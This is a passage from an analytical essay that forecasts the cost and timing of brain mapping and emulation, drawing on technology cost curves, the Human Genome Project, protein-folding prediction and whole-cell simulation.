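Farmer and Lafond's formula, with their correction for runs of good and bad years, can put an error band around the 69-year forecast. The formula needs a value for K, the size of the yearly shocks, and the connectome series has too few points to estimate it. In Farmer and Lafond's data, though, technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and that relationship suggests a K of about 0.12 for neuron mapping. The 95% band for 2093 then runs from about a hundredth of a cent to one dollar per neuron, a 10,000-fold range. The optimistic edge of the band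 reaches one cent in about 2068 and the pessimistic edge in about 2151.

A shorter forecast is more useful. For 2044, as far ahead as Farmer and Lafond tested, the central estimate is $7 per neuron, with a band from about $1 to $43. The mouse connectome target of $10 per neuron falls within that band if a mouse neuron costs as much to map as a fly neuron.

In Farmer and Lafond's method, the estimated rate of decline depends only on the first and last costs in the series. Gaps in the middle do little harm, but a mistake at either end directly affects the forecast, and the error band doesn't account for such mistakes. If the series ends with Schons's $1,000 for proofreading a rodent neuron instead of $100 for small animals, the cost has halved only four times since 1986.

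| Latest cost per neuron | Assumed pace | Years per halving | Years to $10 (mouse target) | Years to $0.01 (human target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100, small animals | Since the 1986 worm | 5.2 | 17 | 69 |
| $100, small animals | DNA sequencing | 1.2 | 4 | 16 |
| $1,000, rodent proofreading only | Since the 1986 worm | 9.4 | 62 | 156 |
| $1,000, rodent proofreading only | DNA sequencing | 1.2 | 8 | 20 |

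No row in the table is a good forecast. The two rows based on the worm differ by 87 years because of the choice of animal, before allowing for random shocks. Farmer and Lafond describe the underlying difficulty as finding "invariant units". Their example of a unit that changed is the television set, which has improved enormously in quality. Nagy and colleagues would have rejected the connectome series because it lacks ten consecutive years of data and its unit changes from one animal to the next.

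Wright's law relates cost to the number of neurons mapped so far rather than to the date. Going from one worm to one fly took that number from 300 to about 140,000, or 8.9 doublings, while the cost per neuron halved 7.4 times. The cost therefore fell by about 44% per doubling. At that rate, researchers would have to map about 9 billion neurons, equivalent to 130 mouse brains, to reach one cent per neuron. This figure is very sensitive to which maps one counts. But if Wright's law is right, the cost will not fall on schedule unless someone pays for that mapping, a condition that forecasts by date leave out.

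### Trends that stopped

Airliner speed is the standard example of a trend that stopped. The leading airliners of the mid-1930s cruised at roughly 300 km/h, and the first successful jets of the late 1950s cruised at roughly 900 km/h. Airliners still cruise at about 900 km/h today. If their speed had kept tripling every 22 years, they would now fly at more than 24,000 km/h, not far below the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

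The obstacle was partly physical and partly economic. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so going faster burns much more fuel. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it was expensive to run, and its sonic boom kept it from flying supersonically over most land. Airlines mostly bought cheaper, more efficient aircraft instead. Someone who plotted only top speeds up to 1960 could not have predicted this.

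Farmer and Lafond report that electricity from new US nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive over the period they plotted, after the first commercial plant opened in 1956. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) describes this as "negative learning", in which costs rise as experience grows. One reason is that later reactors had to meet stricter safety requirements, which made them a slightly different product. Companies also build reactors on site, in small numbers and often to different designs, so they repeat the same work much less often than a solar factory does.

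Some trends have limits that can be calculated in advance. Baumgärtner and Farmer note that if solar and wind power kept spreading at their current exponential rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. Their growth has to slow before then, so under Wright's law their costs would also fall more slowly.

Trends can also speed up. DNA sequencing costs began to fall faster in 2008, and *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of space launch costs, reports that since about 2010 costs have fallen more with each doubling of payload than they did before. Past trends therefore don't set an upper limit on progress. But accelerations are hard to forecast, because earlier data don't show when they will come or how large they will be.

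Progress may be easier to sustain in mapping brains than in recording their activity. Schons says that slicing, imaging and reconstruction generally work across species, which makes mapping the kind of repetitive work that factories get better at. Recording living brains often requires a separate breakthrough for each organism, because animals differ in their genetics, in how well they tolerate being held still and in how deep their neurons lie. Recording is therefore more like building a series of different reactors, where lessons from one may not carry over to the next.

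### Why the slowest step sets the pace

A technology can stall even while its most visible part keeps improving. In Baumgärtner and Farmer's data, the cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore forecast that wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and will never fall below about $35. For solar power, the cost of modules and the other costs have both fallen by about 12% a year. They expect solar power to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, or $12 to $15 if deployment slows as they think it must.

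A small calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that mapping a neuron costs $100, of which $90 is for proofreading and $10 is for everything else. Suppose also that proofreading improves at the pace of DNA sequencing, while the rest improves at the historical pace for connectomes. After t years the total cost C, in dollars, is

C(t) = 90 · 2^(−t/1.2) + 10 · 2^(−t/5.2)

After ten years, the cost of proofreading has fallen to 28 cents and the cost of the rest to $2.64, so the total has fallen from $100 to $2.92. The total has halved about every two years, and extrapolating that trend would give a cost of one cent 26 years after the start. It actually takes 52 years, because most of the remaining cost is in the step that improves slowly. If one dollar of the original $100 never became cheaper, the total would never fall below a dollar.

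The same reasoning applies to the capabilities that emulation needs, except that emulation must wait for the last of them to be ready. At the growth rates in the 2025 survey of the field, recording would close its 860,000-fold gap for a human brain in 50 to 85 years. Cutting the time for mapping from 69 years to 16 would bring emulation forward by 19 years if recording takes 50 years, but not at all if recording takes 85. Inferring neurons' activity from their structure could therefore matter more than cheaper proofreading.

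Delays can also add up when one step has to wait for another, as when recording has to finish before mapping destroys the brain. Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply across a pipeline with "dozens of sequential dependencies and failure modes", because much of the work involves handling tissue at speeds set by chemistry and physics. His optimistic forecast is a first human emulation by the late 2040s, provided researchers have already succeeded with a brain of under a million neurons. He allows that it could arrive 20 to 50 years later and cost ten times as much.

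## What does the Human Genome Project show?

The Human Genome Project determined the order of most of the three billion chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA. It began in 1990 with a 15-year schedule and finished in 2003, two years early, although eminent biologists had called it impractical or pointless. The project is good evidence that brain mapping could become far cheaper if somebody funds it on an industrial scale. It is much weaker evidence about emulation, because the project's scientists only had to read the genome, not predict an organism from it.

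Kurzweil cited the project in his 2010 reply to Myers. He argued that halfway through the project, scientists had sequenced only 1% of the genome, and sceptics declared it a failure. But the amount sequenced was doubling every year, and 1% is about seven doublings from 100%, so the project was complete seven years later.

### Was the project behind at its halfway point?

Kurzweil's arithmetic is right, since seven doublings multiply a quantity by 128, but his dates are harder to match to the record. The project was planned to take 15 years from 1990, so its halfway point would have been about 1998. By October of that year, sequencing centres had finished 180 million human bases, or 6% of the genome. The project ended in 2003, and seven years before that was 1996. That is close to the middle of the 13 years it took, but nobody in 1996 knew it would end early.

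The project's centres had finished about 6% of the human genome by 1998, which was more than its leaders had planned. Their goal for 1993 to 1998 was 80 million bases from all organisms combined, which would have been less than 3% of the human genome even if every base had been human. The centres finished 291 million, including 111 million from other species.

Most of the early effort went into maps and tools. Cook-Deegan's *Early Skirmishes* describes a forum in July 1986 at which biologists settled on two phases. Researchers would first improve the technology and map landmarks along the chromosomes, so that they could work out where each sequenced fragment belonged. They would move on to sequencing only after reviewing that work. The biologist Leroy Hood argued that better machines would make the later work faster and more efficient. Pilot projects for large-scale human sequencing began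 only in 1996, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*.

Reports from the time don't suggest that most observers had given up on the project. Nextgov's *DNA decoding draws competition* (1998) said it had reached its halfway point ahead of schedule. *New Five-Year Plan in Process as HGP Passes Midpoint* (1998) was similarly confident, though it appeared in the project's own newsletter, Human Genome News. But Russo, in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, called the 10% or so completed at this stage "disappointing", and Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who were managing the project, recalled in *The Human Genome Project* (2003) moments of "great anxiety" that it might fail.

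Kurzweil was right that having sequenced only a small percentage of the genome at the project's midpoint need not mean failure. But the percentage was small partly by design, and the project's leaders had a budget and a schedule for sequencing the rest. Kurzweil's reasoning correctly puts the MICrONS sample, which is 0.2% of a mouse brain, nine doublings from a whole brain, but it doesn't show how long a doubling will take or who will pay for it.

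### How much of the growth came from technology?

The project had two standards of completeness. A finished sequence had no more than one error in 10,000 bases, while a working draft could have gaps and more errors.

| Date | Share of genome finished | Share sequenced, including drafts |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | 6% | not given |
| Early 1999 | 9% | 16% |
| June 2000 | 24% | 87% |
| April 2003 | 99% of the gene-containing part | 99% of the gene-containing part |

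The 1999 row uses NHGRI's figures. The figures for June 2000, when the project announced its draft, come from Walgate's *Public or private?*, and the 2003 figures come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals*.

Going from 6% to completion takes about four doublings, and the centres did it in four and a half years. That is close to Kurzweil's one doubling a year. But Kurzweil offered the genome as an example of exponential progress in technology, and output can also double because funding doubles.

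In October 1998 the project's sequencing centres could finish 90 million bases a year at about $0.50 each. The goal for the next five years was 500 million a year at $0.25 or less, so the planners expected the price to halve only once. By November 2002 the centres could finish over 1,400 million a year at under $0.09 each.

Capacity had therefore risen almost 16-fold, or four doublings. A fall in price by a factor of about 5.6 accounts for two and a half of these, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Running at full capacity would have cost about $45 million a year in 1998 and $126 million in 2002. The planners' targets implied $125 million for 2002, so they were almost exactly right about spending. They greatly underestimated how far the price would fall, which is a point in the optimists' favour. However, the price halved about every 20 months, not every year.

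NHGRI's funding for sequencing centres rose 2.8-fold from 1998 to 2002, the same factor as in the calculation above. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, lists the funding for each centre. The total was $23 million in 1996, about $71 million in 1998 and $199 million in 2002. It doubled three times from 1996 to 2002, so money could explain nearly half of Kurzweil's seven doublings. This estimate is rough because NHGRI was one of several funders.

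The project's planners had always assumed that more money could bring the completion date forward. In 1987 a committee of the US National Research Council considered options ranging from $50 million a year, finishing in 2025, to $200 million a year, finishing in 2000. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, worried that members would pick the middle option to seem reasonable. He suggested adding one at $500 million, and the committee settled on about $200 million.

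### Machines and competition

The project used a method invented by the biochemist Frederick Sanger. An enzyme copies a stretch of DNA, and chemically altered bases stop the copying at random points. In the automated version, a coloured dye shows which base each copy ends on, so sorting the copies by length gives the sequence. One run reads only about 500 bases, so software assembles the genome from many overlapping stretches.

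At first, laboratories sorted the copies in slabs of gel. In the late 1990s manufacturers introduced machines that sorted them in thin tubes called capillaries, with much less human help. Collins and colleagues say the new machines performed poorly for their first few months in 1999. But by January 2000 the 20 centres were together sequencing 1,000 bases a second, whereas the best-equipped laboratories of the mid-1980s each managed about 1,000 a day. Together the centres were about 86,400 times as fast as one of those laboratories, and the average centre was about 4,300 times as fast.

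In May 1998 a new company, Celera Genomics, announced that it would sequence the genome itself. The public project's leaders responded by planning a working draft for the end of 2001 and bringing the final deadline forward from 2005 to 2003. In February 1999 Francis Collins, who led the US effort, proposed having the draft ready by spring 2000, which meant output would have to rise about tenfold within months. The sequencing centres had found that attempts to raise output by more than two or three times in a year nearly always failed. This attempt succeeded, with help from new grants of $81.6 million from NHGRI and about $77 million from the Wellcome Trust.

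People disagreed about how much competition sped up the project. Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule* reported that the leaders attributed the earlier date to efficient sequencing, while some researchers attributed it to the race. Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution* argues that the project would probably have finished later without Celera. Collins and colleagues also mention Celera, but add that the necessary software, automation and machines already existed, and that some centre directors had wanted to speed up since the mid-1990s. Both accounts can be right, because the technology made a tenfold increase possible and a rival gave the leaders a reason to attempt it that year. Nobody could have predicted the date of that decision from technological trends alone.

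The whole project cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Only about $450 million of its spending went on sequencing the human genome: $300 million for the draft and $150 million for finishing. The rest included maps, technology development and the genomes of other organisms. The $450 million is therefore the figure to compare with a connectome's cost per neuron multiplied by the number of neurons. A budget for a first mouse or human connectome would also have to cover the years of preparation.

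Correcting errors was also a smaller part of the genome project than it is of connectomics. Finishing made up a third of the cost of sequencing the genome, while proofreading makes up about 90% of Wellcome's 2023 estimate for a mouse connectome. Cheaper machines could solve most of the genome project's cost problem, but connectomics needs software that can replace skilled human judgement.

### What the sceptics objected to

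Some of the early objections were technical. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, estimated in the mid-1980s that sequencing the genome would take 100 years. Issues in Science and Technology says this would have been about right if the technology had stayed as it was in 1985.

Baltimore's estimate was similar to that of Walter Gilbert, one of the project's strongest advocates. At a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1986, Gilbert said that sequencing the genome would take more than 1,000 years at the existing rate of two million bases a year. He thought that might fall to 100 years with no special effort, and that a dedicated project of 30,000 person-years could go much faster. He differed from Baltimore mainly in wanting to change the conditions behind the estimate. Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years for proofreading a mouse connectome is also based on the technology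 of its time, and people who cite it as proof that the task is hopeless repeat the mistake of treating those conditions as fixed.

Optimists also made mistakes. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that the earliest estimate, from 1984–85, was about $100 million over 10 to 20 years. The time estimate was right, but the project cost 27 times as much as predicted, and even the human sequence alone cost four and a half times as much.

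Other objections were financial. Gilbert's $3 billion figure caused an uproar at Cold Spring Harbor, mainly because younger scientists feared for their own grants. The geneticist David Botstein warned against anything that would "indenture all of us" to an enormous project like the Space Shuttle. He joked that if Lewis and Clark had mapped the American West a millimetre at a time, they would still be in North Dakota. That year he also spoke of the "mindless big science of sequencing genomes", though Issues in Science and Technology says he was not entirely serious.

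Opposition continued after the project had funding. In 1990, 55 scientists from 33 institutions wrote to the National Institutes of Health to protest. In *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*, Utz found that cost was the only objection they all raised. Several added that the work would be repetitive and attract few good scientists.

The project stayed within its budget and attracted plenty of talent, so some of these fears were wrong. Its success doesn't show whether the same money would have achieved more in small laboratories, because nobody tried that alternative.

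The critics also improved the project. Botstein and other sceptics joined the National Research Council's committee, and Botstein drew up its budget options. The committee recommended mapping the genome first, studying other organisms and awarding grants through peer review, so the project that succeeded differed somewhat from the one Botstein had attacked.

The remaining objections were scientific. The cancer researcher Robert Weinberg expected geneticists to wade "through a sea of drivel" to find a little information, because so little of the genome codes for proteins. Janet Stavnezer, an immunologist who signed one of the 1990 letters, called about 95% of the genome junk. Biologists have since found that some of the noncoding regions help to control genes, and Stavnezer now calls the project "most important and wonderful".

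Botstein's scientific objection has held up better. According to MIT Technology Review's *Botstein's Caveat* (2000), he argued that a human sequence alone would be like a complete set of Egyptian hieroglyphics without a Rosetta stone. His concern was that people would have trouble reading the sequence, not that sequencing would fail.

*A Student's Guide to Neural Circuit Tracing* compares scepticism about large connectomes with early doubts about the genome project's scientific value, cost and technical difficulty. The project's completion is a good answer to people who think that mapping a brain is too expensive or too laborious, but it did not refute Botstein's kind of objection.

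### The cost curve after 2001

The project's most famous legacy in technology forecasting is NHGRI's graph of the cost of sequencing a genome. The cost halved every 1.2 years on average, but the pace differed greatly across three periods.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 5 months |
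| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $562 | 34 months |

More than half of the halvings in cost happened in four of the 21 years. Extending the first period's trend would have given a cost of $1.3 million for October 2011, nearly 170 times too high. Extending the second period's trend would have given about a hundredth of a cent for May 2022.

The sharp fall in cost came from a new way of sequencing. Older machines sorted copies of DNA by length in a limited number of capillaries. Newer ones read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel, identifying each letter as an enzyme adds it. A separate NHGRI programme helped by funding risky technology aimed at a $1,000 genome while the large centres concentrated on production.

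The product changed at the same time. The new machines' reads were only 75 to 150 bases long, too short to assemble easily into a human genome from scratch, so laboratories aligned them to the sequence the Human Genome Project had already produced at much greater cost. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say that the "$1000 genome" is really "the $1000 alignment".

Brain mappers can't rely on a reference in the same way. *What connectomics can learn from genomics* (Chen and Flint, 2021) points out that every mouse brain is unique. Some strains have nearly twice as many of certain retinal cells as others, although all of them can see. A first mouse connectome would help train tracing software and identify cell types, which should make later connectomes cheaper. But a laboratory couldn't work out a second mouse's wiring by matching short fragments of its neurons to the first mouse's map. Predicting that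 connectome costs will fall as steeply as sequencing costs did at their fastest therefore assumes that connectomics has a similar shortcut, which it may not.

The NHGRI curve also excludes quality control, technology development and most analysis, including assembly. Its figures are estimates for a standard genome, based on the price of raw data, and for much of the period the centres were mainly sequencing other things. Real projects could cost more. The dog genome, which is similar in size to the human genome, cost about $30 million and was published in 2005, when NHGRI's estimate was about $14 million.

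Even the human genome was less complete in 2003 than the celebrations implied. The project's leaders had defined success as sequencing 95% of the gene-containing part, and they exceeded that. Info Nexus' *How the Human Genome Project Transformed Modern Medicine* says that another consortium filled the last 8% of the genome only in 2022. That was 19 years later, longer than the project itself had taken. It took so long because much of the missing DNA was highly repetitive. When the same sequence occurs many times, a read of 500 bases may fit equally well in several places, and resolving the ambiguity required machines with far longer reads.

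Gaps in the genome sequence did little harm to most of its users. In 1986 the geneticist Walter Bodmer argued that a third of the genome would already be valuable, whereas a trip to Mars is worthless if the astronaut gets only a third of the way. To some extent this is also true of connectomes, because a map of one circuit can be useful on its own. A partial map is much less useful for emulation, because even a small gap can break the traces of long nerve fibres.

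### How reading a brain differs from reading a genome

Every position in a genome holds one of four letters, so biologists knew what they had to record before they started. At two bits per letter, the finished sequence fits into about 750 megabytes. Chen and Flint cite an estimate of a million terabytes of images for one mouse brain, over a billion times more. The finished connectome would be far smaller than the images, so this comparison is a little unfair. More importantly, researchers have no agreed list of what to record from a brain, because they don't yet know how much detail an emulation needs.

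Sequencers could also check their results. Each centre sent randomly chosen files to two others for checking, and coordinators tracked the evidence for each of about 27,000 joins between neighbouring pieces of sequence. Anyone who doubted a letter could sequence that stretch again.

Connectomics has a similar check, because a second proofreader can retrace a neuron. A model's parameters are harder to verify, because the independent measurements needed to check them come largely from recordings of living neurons, which are still incomplete for every animal.

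### From a sequence to an organism

Knowing a sequence is also very different from knowing what it does. MIT Technology Review noted that by 2000 scientists had understood the exact molecular cause of sickle-cell anaemia for 25 years and still had no cure. Before the project, many scientists expected humans to have over 100,000 protein-coding genes. Humans turned out to have 20,000 to 25,000, not many more than a roundworm, so even an accurate gene count could not explain why humans are so much more complex than roundworms.

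The project's advocates understood that sequencing the genome would not be enough to explain it. At Cold Spring Harbor, Gilbert warned against confusing the sequence with "a total knowledge of all science". A month later he proposed adding a third phase, in which biologists would work out what the genes do. He allowed about five years for mapping and ten for sequencing, and expected the third phase to occupy much of biology in the twenty-first century.

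Connectome researchers face a similar gap. Chen and Flint describe cases in which wiring did explain function. In the fly's visual system, for example, the inputs to certain cells are arranged in the same direction as the movement those cells detect. But researchers found this by asking a specific question about cells they already knew were sensitive to direction. Chen and Flint add that a dense map of mouse cortex with 153,171 synapses had not led to major insights into how the brain works.

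Advocates of emulation can reply that building a correct model doesn't require insights of this kind. The genome project would better support that reply if it had included an equivalent step, such as computing an organism's development from its DNA, but nobody attempted that. Even for the worm, a genome sequence, available since 1998, and a connectome have not been enough to produce a great model.

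## What do protein folding and whole-cell models show?

Protein folding and whole-cell modelling resemble brain emulation more closely than genome sequencing does, because researchers in both fields try to compute what a biological system does from a description of its parts. Computers can now predict the folded shapes of most proteins, and a model published in 2026 simulates a very simple bacterium from birth to division. Neither achievement required tracking every atom, which is encouraging for emulation. But both depended on large sets of measurements, and neuroscience doesn't yet have a comparable set for any brain.

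### Levinthal's count

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, often within seconds. The order of the amino acids largely determines the shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. For more than 50 years, biologists have been trying to predict the shape from the order.

The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal made the best-known calculation of how hard protein folding might be. In *How to Fold Graciously* (1969), the published notes of a talk, he considered a chain of 150 amino acids whose shape depends on about 300 angles of rotation. Even if each angle only had to be right to about a tenth of a radian, the chain would have 10^300 possible configurations.

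Textbooks usually give a smaller version of this calculation. *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) uses a chain of 100 bonds with three possible states each, which gives 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. A protein that tried 10^13 shapes a second would need about 10^27 years to try them all, while the universe is about 10^10 years old.

Levinthal reasoned that a protein that folds in a few seconds can try at most about 10^8 shapes, so something must guide the folding. He suggested that neighbouring amino acids quickly form stable local structures, which then limit how the rest of the chain can fold. He did not conclude that folding was impossible or that nobody would ever predict it.

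Zwanzig and colleagues showed how little guidance is enough. In their model each bond is either correct or incorrect, and it switches between the two at random, independently of the others. An incorrect bond costs some extra energy, U. The average time to reach the fully correct shape is approximately

T = (1 + K)^N / (N · k₀),  K = 2e^(−U/kT)

Here N is the number of bonds, k₀ is the rate at which a correct bond goes wrong, and K is k₀ divided by the rate at which incorrect bonds correct themselves. The 2 is there because each bond has two incorrect states, and kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion. With 100 bonds and a correction rate of a billion per second, the formula gives these times:

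| Energy cost of an incorrect bond | Average time to fold |
|---|---|
| None | about 8 × 10^28 years |
| 1 kT | about 380,000 years |
| 2 kT | about 1 second |
| 3 kT | about 1 microsecond |

The model is deliberately crude, and Zwanzig and colleagues did not expect it to be directly useful for real proteins. But it shows that the number of possible shapes is a very poor guide to how long folding takes, because a small local penalty for each mistake shortens the search by dozens of orders of magnitude.

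The number of possible brain states would therefore be a weak argument against modeling a brain. A running model only has to compute the next state from the present one, not search through all the others. Setting the model's trillions of parameters does require a search, but measurements of individual neurons and synapses could guide it, much as the energy penalty guides a protein as it folds.

### Simulating the physics

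One way to predict how a protein folds is to simulate the process. In molecular dynamics, a computer stores the position and velocity of every atom in the protein and the surrounding water. It calculates the forces between the atoms using approximate formulas called a force field, moves each atom slightly and repeats the calculation. Each step covers about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. Even small proteins often take a millisecond or more to fold.

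Early researchers therefore left out most of the detail. Levitt and Warshel's *Computer simulation of protein folding* (1975) used a very simple representation of BPTI, a small protein from cattle. Under certain conditions, the model folded from an open chain into something close to the protein's natural shape.

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, later built a supercomputer called Anton, with chips designed for molecular dynamics. In 2010 it reported simulating BPTI atom by atom for a full millisecond, about 100 times longer than earlier simulations of this kind. BPTI was already folded at the start of that run. The following year the laboratory reported simulations in which 12 other small proteins folded on their own, mostly into shapes close to those found by experiment. The simulations also showed the order in which parts of each protein formed.

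Those 12 proteins had only 10 to 80 amino acids each, and the researchers chose them because they fold quickly. Many natural proteins have several hundred amino acids and fold far more slowly. The first Anton simulated about 10 microseconds a day, so a protein that takes one second to fold would have taken nearly 300 years to simulate. Later versions are much faster, but Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, note two difficulties besides speed. It is hard to model protein physics accurately enough, and a protein's stability depends on its surroundings.

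Of the two main approaches to protein folding, this one is closer to emulation because it computes the process that leads to the final shape. Its results for small systems are encouraging, but the other approach made accurate prediction routine.

### Learning from measured structures

AlphaFold 2, which Jumper and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. It is a neural network trained mainly on structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined protein shapes.

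To predict a new protein's shape, the software first searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, the amino acids there are probably in contact, because a change in one often requires a compensating change in the other.

The network then works with two tables, one of the related sequences and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids. It passes information back and forth between them through 48 processing blocks. Some operations on the second table use three amino acids at once, because the distances between three points in ordinary space must be consistent with each other.

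Finally, the network converts the tables into a three-dimensional shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. It repeats the whole calculation several times, using each result as an input to the next round, and estimates how reliable each part of the predicted shape is.

The main test of such methods is CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have determined, or will soon determine, but have not published. Entrants therefore can't fit their methods to the answers, and their predictions are compared with independently measured structures.

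In the 2020 round, AlphaFold's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). That is less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms. The next best method's error was 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold was also accurate outside the competition, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close match in the training data.

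According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy at CASP improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and the most difficult proteins remained intractable. Large improvements followed in 2018 and 2020, so a forecast based on the first two decades would have been far too pessimistic.

### What AlphaFold needed and what it leaves out

The speed of the breakthrough is a little misleading, because laboratories had been collecting the training data for decades. In *Starting at Go* (2023), the cell biologist James Rothman calls AlphaFold revolutionary but acknowledges its debt to this experimental work. By 2021 experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, each of which could take months or years. If each structure took one person six months, they would represent 50,000 person-years of work, half of Wellcome's 2023 estimate for proofreading a mouse connectome.

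But the archive covered only a small fraction of the billions of protein sequences that biologists knew. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that even for human proteins, experimental structures covered only 17% of the amino acids. AlphaFold therefore shows that a learned method can predict much that nobody has measured, if it has enough good examples. This is the strongest reason to hope that researchers could learn to infer a neuron's activity from its structure.

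The related sequences were just as important as the structures. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences. AlphaFold is also much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with different proteins.

By the definitions used for brains, AlphaFold is a simulation and not an emulation, because it predicts a protein's final shape without reproducing how the chain reaches it. Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from the network, and these improve smoothly towards the final answer. But they are stages in the network's calculation, and the method doesn't link them to the stages through which a real protein folds. AlphaFold also usually predicts one likely shape, although many proteins have to move between several to work.

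Newer systems have reduced some of these gaps. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. BioEmu, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, generates a range of shapes a protein takes, but not the path between them. Its training data included more than 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular dynamics. Protein researchers can therefore use slow physical simulations to train fast learned models. Brain modellers can't yet do the same with confidence, because they have no whole-brain simulation they trust enough to use as training data.

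### Modelling a whole cell

Whole-cell models are a closer parallel to brain emulation. Their builders start with an inventory of parts, add rules for how the parts interact, run the model and compare it with a living organism.

The first nearly complete model was of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasitic bacterium with 525 genes. *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi et al., 2012) used more than 1,900 measured parameters from over 900 publications. Some measurements contradicted each other. For example, the measured amount of DNA per cell was less than a third of the calculated mass of the chromosome, so the team had to reconcile the two.

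Karr and colleagues divided the cell's activities into 28 processes, such as metabolism and copying DNA, and modeled each with its own type of mathematics. They assumed scale separation in time, meaning that the processes are approximately independent for up to one second. The computer runs each process separately for a simulated second, updates a shared description of the cell and repeats this until the cell divides. The model would be wrong if important interactions between the processes took less than a second.

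The model reproduced the bacterium's doubling time and chemical composition, but the team had used those data to build it. Checks against independent data were less exact. The predicted concentrations of small molecules were within a factor of ten of measurements from *E. coli*, a different bacterium, for every molecule in one dataset and for 70% of those in another. By following up the model's predictions with experiments, biologists also found reaction rates and gene functions they had missed.

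Human labour was a much greater obstacle than computing power. *Multi-scale models of whole cells* describes the modelling work as a "monumental undertaking" that produced nearly 3,000 pages of code. By contrast, *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* reports that simulating one cell division took 10 hours on a 128-core cluster, about as long as a real cell takes to divide. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* reports that a simulation takes about one day on a single core, which suggests that the cluster could run many cells at once.

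### The minimal cell

Later work has focused on JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute stripped down to 493 genes. In 2022 a group led by Zan Luthey-Schulten at the University of Illinois published a model of its metabolism, growth and use of genetic information.

The inputs came from several kinds of measurement. Thornburg, Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell*, had already combined counts of the cell's proteins with measured reaction rates. Three-dimensional images of frozen cells showed the cell's outline and the positions of its ribosomes, the machines that make proteins, but not the path of the chromosome. *Generating Chromosome Geometries in a Minimal Cell From Cryo-Electron Tomograms* describes how researchers generated possible paths that fit around the ribosomes, then compared them with experimental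 maps of which stretches of DNA touch.

According to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, the 2022 model generally reproduced experimental findings and showed how imbalances in the cell's energy economy slow the reading of genes and the making of proteins. But knowledge of the cell's parts was still incomplete. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, an earlier study of the same bacterium, identified 30 genes that the cell needs to survive but whose functions were unclear.

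The 2026 model adds movement and division. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) simulates the complete cell cycle in three dimensions, including membrane growth and chromosome copying. Fluorescence images of real cells constrain how the simulated cell grows. The researchers used the Delta supercomputer, according to *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026), published by their university, the University of Illinois. Simulating one 105-minute cycle took six days on two GPUs, about 80 times as long as the cycle takes in a real cell.

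R&D World reports that the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one. That is an impressive match for a model that averages the behaviour of individual molecules and ignores atoms. But the University of Illinois says the team repeatedly tested the simulation against experiments and refined it, so the timing was not a blind prediction like those CASP requires.

The model still has gaps. It makes too little of some large proteins because it doesn't simulate several ribosomes working on one RNA molecule at once. Nobody knows how this bacterium separates the two copies of its chromosome before dividing, so the modellers added an artificial force that pushes them apart.

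That force counts against the idea that an emulator needs only a list of parts and local rules. The team had a complete genome and a very well-studied cell, yet a mechanism was missing, and they could replace it only because they knew what it should achieve. A brain modeller might make similar repairs, but a repair that produces the right behaviour in one situation may fail in another, and a brain faces many more situations than a bacterium in a laboratory dish.

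Models of the same cell in finer physical detail are less advanced. Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, built a model of the whole minimal cell from small groups of atoms, but had not yet simulated how it changes over time. In February 2026 *Compartment-guided assembly of large-scale molecular models with Bentopy* described a version with 7,193 proteins at about half the cell's real diameter, so about an eighth of its volume. The models that run through a complete life cycle leave out most of this detail, which is good evidence for scale separation in cells but doesn't establish it for brains.

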